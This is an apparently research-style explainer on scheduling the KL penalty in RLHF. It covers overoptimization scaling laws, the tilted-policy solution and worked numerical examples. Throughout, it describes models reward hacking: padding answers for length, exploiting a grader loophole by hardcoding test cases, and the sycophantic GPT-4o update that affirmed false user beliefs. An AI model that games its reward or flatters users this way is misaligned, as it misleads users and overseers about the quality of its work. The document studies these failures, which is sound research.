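# Scheduling optimization pressure against a learned reward during training

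## What is optimization pressure against a learned reward, and how can it be scheduled?

Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards a high score and away from its starting behaviour. It matters most when the score comes from a learned reward, which is a second model trained on human judgements to grade the first model's outputs. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a model under enough pressure tends to drift towards outputs that the reward scores too highly. Developers can keep the pressure constant throughout training or change it over time. One schedule starts by making the model closely imitate a trusted model, then loosens this constraint step by step, in the hope that the model will exploit the reward's errors less than it would under constant pressure.

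### From imitation to a learned reward

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training an assistant usually begins with imitation. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model until it gives those responses high probability. This stage is called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. It requires somebody to write the good responses, but for many tasks people recognise a good answer far more easily than they produce one.

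In the next stage, annotators therefore compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, which uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It gives each response a score r and models the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing scores that make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

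In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes those that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. This cycle repeats many times. No person reads the responses during this stage, so the scores alone determine what the policy does more of. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT inherited, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

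Optimizing a learned reward can raise the score while making answers worse for the user, as happens with length. Annotators often find a complex answer hard to judge and take its length as a sign of thoroughness, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores longer answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how responses then grow longer as training proceeds, padded with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

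The proxy reward is the reward that training maximizes, here the reward model's score. The true reward is what the designers want. Nobody can measure it directly, so experiments often use human judgement or a stronger "gold" reward model in its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without the intended improvement. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises but the true reward, which usually rises at first, falls. Lambert points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does badly at its task on new examples. An overoptimized model still scores well on new examples, but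 the score does not accurately measure what the designers want.

Like reward models, other proxies can reward the wrong thing, including tests that check a program, rules that check a mathematical answer, and language models prompted to act as judges. Some of the evidence on scheduling comes from settings that use these other proxies.

### The penalized objective

The standard way to limit pressure is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed copy of the model that is usually the product of the imitation stage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought this penalty into the training of language models on human comparisons, and most later work keeps its form:

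$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a response from the current policy π, r(x, y) is the response's proxy reward, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses. KL(π‖π_ref), the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the current policy's responses. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies behave identically. The KL coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat.

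Suppose the reference policy would produce a certain exploit once in a million responses, and the trained policy now produces it half the time. The logarithm of that ratio is about 13 nats, so each such response incurs a penalty of about 1.3 points when the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and about 0.13 when β is 0.01. If the exploit adds one point of proxy reward, it lowers the total reward by about 0.3 points at β = 0.1 but raises it by about 0.87 at β = 0.01.

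A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β gives the proxy reward more influence. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference could produce. The penalty then no longer restrains the policy if those scores are wrong. A large β can also block useful learning, because the penalty doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of outputs. A heavy KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, preventing most of the improvement that reinforcement learning was supposed to produce.

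Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several purposes. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style-writing tasks, it was also part of the task, since annotators judged only the style and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the second purpose concerns reward hacking. A schedule for β affects all of them, which is one reason an improvement under a schedule may have nothing to do with hacking.

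### The controls that change pressure over time

The coefficient β controls optimization pressure only indirectly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they set a KL target instead. After each update, their controller compares the current KL with the target and raises β if KL is too high or lowers it if KL is too low, changing β by at most 2% at a time. Raising the target during training would give a schedule defined by KL divergence rather than by β.

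A developer can also add an imitation loss, a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to a fixed body of text. InstructGPT's training did this with text from the model's original training data. Lowering that term's weight during a run raises the pressure on the proxy reward even if β stays constant.

With reference resets, the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) usually did this every 200 gradient steps in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty coefficient stays constant throughout such a run, but the policy can move much further from the original reference than it could if the reference were fixed.

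The remaining controls on optimization pressure are the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt, and the stopping time. A higher learning rate moves the policy further per update. Drawing more samples per prompt gives training more chances to find a high-scoring response, whether it is good or merely exploits the reward model. More samples also add pressure without any training. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the top-scoring of n responses, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty, so a run stopped halfway would have reached only about a quarter of the KL.

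A schedule for β describes only part of the optimization pressure in a run, because other training settings can also affect when reward hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems whose test procedure had a loophole. They recorded the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploited the loophole. Changing the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt or the order of problems moved the onset substantially, even with the same starting model.

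The KL reached is the usual measure of pressure after the fact, but it also has limits. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without any gain, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. KL works well as a measure within a single method.

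### Constant, rising and falling schedules

Pressure rises when β falls, so β decreases over a rising schedule. The rising schedule below is one that *ReToolSQL* (2026) used to train a model to write database queries. The other two are illustrative examples on the same scale.

| Schedule of pressure | β, steps 0–40 | β, steps 40–80 | β, from step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
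| Rising | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

*KDRL* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, uses another rising schedule, which lowers β by the same amount at every step until it reaches a floor. Ackermann and colleagues tested one that divides the starting β by the round number, so a start at 0.3 would continue with 0.15, 0.1 and 0.075. Some developers instead keep β at zero throughout. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it.

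### Why a rising schedule might help, and why it might not

People who recommend a rising schedule may be claiming that it makes training more stable, that it delays reward hacking, or that it improves true performance at the end of training. A stable run can still end in reward hacking, and delaying hacking helps little if the run continues past the delay. The arguments for rising schedules differ in which of these claims they support.

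One argument for early restraint is that it leads training to a better solution. The same idea underlies continuation methods, which approach a hard optimization problem through a sequence of problems that starts with an easy one. Here the easy problem is imitation, which brings the policy into a good region before the proxy reward takes over. The policy then improves from there instead of settling early on whatever happened to score well. Consistent with this, *KDRL* reports that a linearly falling β gave the best overall performance among the settings tried. But its penalty pulled the model towards a teacher rather than towards the model's own starting point, so a large β early on supplied new skill as well as restraint. The result is therefore evidence about learning to reason, and only weak evidence about hacking.

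Deng and colleagues found that training on the easier programming problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, and correct answers to those are too rare to compete much with the exploit. The experiment varied the order of problems, not β, but it is evidence against a general rule that starting gently is safe.

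A different argument is that developers can keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The reward model is trained on responses from an early policy, and its scores become less trustworthy as the current policy moves away from them. If developers keep the policy nearby, collect comparisons on its new responses, refit the reward model and only then loosen the penalty, the policy need never move far beyond the responses the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues did the refitting part, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time, though on the simpler style tasks the extra labels made no real difference. The argument depends heavily on refitting. If the reward model stays fixed, loosening the penalty slowly takes the policy to the same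 unreliable region as loosening it quickly, unless the slower schedule moves the policy in a different direction.

The last argument concerns rare exploits, which strong restraint early in training might keep from becoming established while ordinary competence grows and competes with them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy happens to produce. If an exploit appears once in a thousand responses, a batch of 16 samples for one prompt contains it about 1.6% of the time and a batch of 64 about 6%. Once it appears, a high score makes it more common in the next batch. Deng and colleagues saw this pattern in a setting where a program could pass by handling only the examples shown in the prompt. Plainly hardcoded answers were at first much rarer than genuine but faulty attempts, but they eventually took over.

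I̶t is less clear that a KL penalty does this job well.

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change, so the first doubling of a rare behaviour adds 0.7 nats, or 0.07 points at β = 0.1. This does little to discourage an exploit that earns several points. The penalty has more effect later, once the exploit is common. The loophole also remains in the learned reward, so training can still find it when the schedule lowers β.

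A simpler view, opposed to all three arguments, is that only the final amount of pressure matters, not how training reaches it. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several values of β and found that the gold score depended only on the KL reached. A stronger penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have. If the same holds when β changes during a run, a rising schedule is an indirect way of choosing when to stop. But each of their runs kept β fixed, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

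"Final pressure" can mean the last value of β or the last value of KL. If every stage of training ran to its optimum, the last β would determine the final policy. Under the same assumption, k rounds of training at β with reference resets would end at the same policy as one round at β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derived this equivalence but found that it failed in practice. Both kinds of run reached similar proxy rewards, but the runs with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. So the path to a given final pressure can affect the result, at least when the reference moves.

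Real runs seldom reach the optimum, so comparing runs by their final β can mislead. A schedule that raises the pressure by lowering β to 0.01 spends most of its steps under a stronger KL penalty than a constant run at 0.01, and will usually end closer to the reference. If it also shows less reward hacking, that may only be because it involved less total optimization. To separate the effect of the schedule from that of the amount of optimization, an experiment has to compare the true reward of the two runs at the same KL, or let each run stop at its own best point.

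## How does true performance change as pressure on the proxy reward rises?

In most published experiments on learned rewards, true performance rises to a peak as pressure increases and then falls. A schedule can therefore improve the final model by making the run end nearer the peak or by raising the peak itself. It can raise the peak only if the curve depends on how training applies the pressure, and the evidence on that is mixed.

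### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this curve. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher score from their gold reward model as the better one in each pair. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of many sizes on the rest. They then optimized GPT-3 policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy averages zero, and one point is one standard deviation of the gold score.

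One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy picked the best of ten samples, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a rambling sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, and by 30,000 samples the gold score on this one had recovered. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score follows a smooth curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

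$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where R is the gold reward, π_init is the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants (b has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β). The constant a sets how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly that gain wears off. The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. For best-of-n sampling the fitted curve is d(a − bd). They chose that form from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score at up to 60,000.

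Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the proxy reward model grew, while b fell smoothly, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline in gold score. More comparison data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's. In these experiments, how much optimization pressure was useful depended mostly on the reward model.

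### Where the peak lies

The peak is where the slope of R is zero:

$$R'(d)=a-b\ln d-b=0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

With illustrative values of a = 0.7 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at about 1.5, where d ≈ 6.05 (a KL of about 37 nats). If a better reward model lowered b to 0.20, the peak would rise to about 2.4 and move to about 148 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall.

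The law also implies that stopping before the peak loses much less of the gain than stopping after it by the same factor. At x times the peak distance, the policy keeps a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the best gain, whatever a and b are. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that stops halfway to the peak keeps about 85% of the best gain, while one that runs for twice as long as it should keeps 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the whole gain is gone.

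If the curve of true performance against KL is fixed, a schedule that slows the growth of KL only spreads the curve over more training steps. The decline starts later, and the developer gets more checkpoints near the peak to choose from, but the best available policy is no better.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and refitted the reward model during training. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds with a fresh reward model for each, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances add up. The law predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·ln k. With b = 0.25 and d = 6, four rounds would add about 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation, and it must break down once the rounds become very short.

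### Does the KL penalty change the curve?

Gao and colleagues tested several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. The penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, but gold reward was the same for every β, so the higher score did not reflect better responses.

This result is compatible with the KL penalty's popularity, because a control that works like early stopping is useful to a developer who can't measure the true reward during training and so can't see when it peaks. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), calls the penalty the main tool against overoptimization in practice. Gao and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence against a different claim, that a larger penalty gives a better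 policy at the same KL, though it covers only one training set-up.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only shrinks the region within which training maximizes a faulty reward. This limits the damage the reward's errors can do but doesn't correct them.

Other forms of restraint do seem able to change how gold reward varies with KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that estimates which responses the reward model's training data cover and keeps the policy among those. Gold reward kept rising under this method at KL values where it had already begun to fall for policies trained with the ordinary KL penalty at several coefficients. The proposed explanation is that KL measures distance from the starting policy equally in all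 directions, while the reward model is reliable further out in some directions than in others, so a policy can safely move far from its starting point if it stays within the data's coverage. Experiments in which reference resets beat every fixed β also suggest that gold reward is not a function of KL alone.

### The same curve in direct preference methods

Soon after reward models became standard, researchers found ways to do without them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on annotators' comparisons by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It still uses a reference policy and a coefficient β, and β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] serves as the reward. One might expect overoptimization to disappear, since the policy never writes responses for a reward model to score during training.

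Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, which sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. Runs with low β peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods.

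Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump but provide little evidence about its exact form. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models did so much less. This is compatible with the small effect of policy size in the earlier experiments, because in direct methods the same network serves as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

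Response length was part of the problem, as it is with ordinary reward models. But when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, true performance still rose and then fell as pressure increased, because the proxy had other errors that training could exploit.

### Why the curve turns

Random error in the reward isn't enough to make true performance fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with a higher proxy reward then selects equally for quality and noise, so each additional point of proxy reward adds half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues use this case to explain why gold reward, their stand-in for true reward, rises more slowly than proxy reward. They attribute the eventual fall in gold reward to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where a pattern such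 as "longer is better" no longer holds.

Too few comparisons can create errors of this kind. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a case with three possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times, but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that they prefer C. If they do, the data contain no example of A beating C, and fitting the reward model to completion drives C's score above A's without limit. A policy that fully maximizes this learned reward always answers C and gets a true reward of 0.

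True reward can still rise before it falls. The best policy under the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r is the proxy reward. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3. If the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the average true reward is the probability of A.

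| β | A (good) | B (poor, scored correctly) | C (poor, overrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 36.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 24.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 6.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.33 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 88.6% |

Under light pressure the policy mostly moves from B to A, because C is too rare to matter. But the weight on C grows much faster as β falls, and C dominates by the time β drops from 1 to 0.5. The reward model's error is the same throughout, but it affects the policy more as pressure rises.

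To reduce overoptimization, Zhu and colleagues gradually replace each recorded choice with the reward model's predicted probability as the reward model trains, so that pairs with few comparisons keep scores close to their initial values. In an experiment with a 125-million-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, ordinary reward models led to overoptimization within a few thousand steps, while the gold reward kept growing with the new method. The analysis covers errors from chance in small samples. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong thing, the reward model will still learn that preference, even with more data and better smoothing.

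### When a small KL is no protection

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes only from the error, these policies are on average no better than the reference.

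A policy can raise its average proxy reward while staying close to the reference policy by very rarely producing responses that the proxy overrates enormously. Suppose the reference policy produces responses overrated by more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces them with probability 1/t instead gains about one point of proxy reward on average. For t = 100, their frequency rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08 nats. For t = 10,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. If the reference probability instead fell as e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of nearly one nat however large t was, so a tight KL limit would rule it out.

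A rising schedule relies on the early, low-KL part of training being safe, which may not be true under heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think that a KL target, which holds the policy at a fixed distance, could do particularly badly here, because a policy that has reached the target can still raise the score by making its exploits more extreme. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training has to find them, and a response that occurs once in a million samples is hard to find. Kwa and colleagues expect that KL would more often grow along with the reward.

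Their measurements are also fairly reassuring. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. It was less clear whether scores for random strings of tokens had a heavy tail. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found none that would make a useful exploit. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by only 0.02 to 0.03 points.

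Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the true reward without bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this is because the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, errors are large for responses of middling quality and absent elsewhere, so the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. With real reward models, features that earn an undeserved score, such as padding or flattery, quite plausibly also make the response worse.

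### Sycophancy can reverse direction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm users' beliefs, even false ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that one of the rewards used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it outweighed the others in training. The update did well in offline tests and users in trials preferred it, though expert testers thought it felt off.

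Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when optimization makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The share of agreeing responses grows exactly when their average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the correcting responses, where r is the learned reward and a lower β means stronger optimization pressure. Under weak pressure, the group with the higher average reward gains share. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the few highest scores in each group, which can change which group gains share.

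In the paper's example, every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score very high. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 5 and the reference policy agrees half the time. The best policy then agrees 60% of the time at β = 2, 52% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.5, so as β falls, sycophancy rises at first and then nearly vanishes. If the two groups swap scores, sycophancy first falls to 40% at β = 2 and then climbs to 97% at β = 0.5. A developer who gradually lowered β in that case would see the model become less sycophantic early in the run, and could easily take this as a reason to continue.

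The reversal is a theoretical result. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and found that agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with the number of samples on those prompts and decreased on the others. The gap in average reward therefore predicted the direction of change over the range of pressure they tested. It is still unknown how often real reward models have tails extreme enough to overturn that prediction.

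### A geometric account and a stopping rule

True reward can also fall without noise or a shortage of data, because the proxy and the true reward are highest for somewhat different behaviour. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The achievable lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Any reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

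Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and slides along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk that the true reward falls grows with pressure.

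This picture gives a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle by which the proxy might be wrong. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{(gain per unit distance in the proxy's own direction)}$$

When the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, the proxy gain per unit distance is cos φ times its maximum. If the true reward can lie at any angle up to θ from the proxy, then once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, further training would lower at least one possible true reward. This condition is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, so for θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy gain per unit distance falls below half its maximum.

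Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems such as grid worlds, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. They varied pressure in two ways, one of which was a bonus for random behaviour, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a random policy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to stop training when any possible true reward would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

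The guarantee depends on knowing θ. If the proxy is further off than the developer assumed, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unrestricted training. The rule finds the best stopping point only if progress on the proxy slows steadily during training. If it doesn't, the rule gives up reward but is still safe. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which for a language model would have an entry for every possible next token after every possible piece of text, so a developer could only estimate it from samples. Karwowski and colleagues suggest also using the stopping condition as a signal that the proxy has become too ambiguous to follow and that the developer should gather more information about the true reward before continuing.

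## Can the path to a given level of pressure change where training ends?

If the proxy reward stays fixed and every stage of training reaches its best policy, a gradual schedule ends at the same policy as an abrupt one. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions, so the path could have some effect. The theory of continuation methods explains when a gradual path reaches a better solution, but "better" there means better on the function being optimized, which here is a flawed proxy.

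### The best policy for each β

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is J(π) = 𝔼_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). Its solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The operation is known as exponential tilting. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference terms cancel:

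$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference" and notes that penalized reinforcement learning amounts to moving the policy towards this one target.

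The target gives no probability to a response that the reference can never produce, as Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice this limit concerns responses too rare to turn up in a sample.

Researchers can also approximate the target without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference, weights each by its tilt, and averages their gold rewards. The gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, as it did under best-of-n sampling. This kind of calculation estimates the gold reward at the target for a given β, regardless of how close a training algorithm gets to that target.

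### How pressure accumulates

Suppose training reaches the tilted policy, and the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again at the same β. The second round tilts a policy that the first has already tilted:

$$\pi_2(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

After k rounds the exponent is k·r/β, the same as after a single round at β/k from the original reference. Five rounds at β = 0.3 therefore exert as much pressure as one round at 0.06. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes how repeatedly updating the reference can also accumulate tilt in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

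If β differs between rounds, the reciprocals add. Rounds at β = 2, 1 and 1/2 give a total of 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, equivalent to a single round at about 0.29, and running them in the opposite order gives the same policy. With a fixed reference, only the last β affects the final policy.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.70, a good one with probability 0.299 and an exploiting one with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

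| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| β = 1/2 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| β = 1/3 | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 2.05 | −0.69 | 3.45 |

Training ends at the last row whether the developer sets β = 1/3 at once, lowers β from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 with a fixed reference, or runs three rounds at β = 1 and resets the reference after each. In every case the exploit starts 299 times rarer than the good answer. Each unit of 1/β multiplies the exploit's odds against the good answer by e², or about 7.4, so the two become equally likely after nearly three units.

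A schedule is still useful here because it stops at intermediate policies, some of which are much better than the final one. True reward peaks at about 0.55 near β = 0.7, and by β = 0.45 the entire gain over the reference is gone. A developer who tests the policy with human judges at each stage could keep the one from β = 1. The proxy reward would not reveal this decline, because it rises with every row of the table.

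A constant-β run may pass through the same policies, only faster. In policy mirror descent, each update raises the reward while a KL penalty keeps the new policy near the previous one. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, study a version with a second penalty towards a fixed reference, whose weight changes over time. For a single prompt, with each complete response treated as one action, their update keeps the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(c·r), where c starts at zero and changes by

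$$c\;\leftarrow\;c+\lambda\,(1-\beta c)$$

Here λ is the step size. For any schedule of β, the policy stays in this family of tilted policies, and the schedule controls only how fast c grows and where it stops. Under this algorithm, two runs with the same KL divergence from the reference have the same true reward. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depended only on KL, although they used a different algorithm.

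### Where real training departs from the ideal

**Incomplete optimization.** Most runs stop before they reach the target, and the policies they pass through depend on the algorithm. Suppose the three-answer policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the proxy reward without a penalty. Each logit then changes at a rate proportional to its answer's probability times how far that answer's reward exceeds the average. At the start, this product is 0.299 × 0.70 for the good answer and 0.001 × 2.70 for the exploit, so the good answer's logit grows about 77 times as fast.

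When this run reaches a KL of 0.87 nats, about 92% of its answers are good and fewer than 0.1% are exploits. Its true reward is 0.92, compared with 0.42 for the tilted policy at the same KL. Its proxy reward is slightly lower than the tilted policy's because it still rarely produces the answer with the highest score. If training continues, the exploit still takes over, but only after hundreds of times as many steps.

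So the path can matter a great deal even at equal KL, but the example gives little support to a rising schedule in particular. In it, slow learning of rare answers and competition from the good answer keep the exploit down. Strong restraint early on would hold back the good answer too, weakening that competition.

**Shared parameters.** A neural network has no separate logit for each response, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. Early training therefore influences which responses the policy produces next. For example, a policy that first learns to give thorough answers may also start to pad them, while one that first learns to check its work may produce fewer of the careless answers that happen to score well. The tilt formula leaves out these interactions, which could favour either a gradual or an abrupt schedule.

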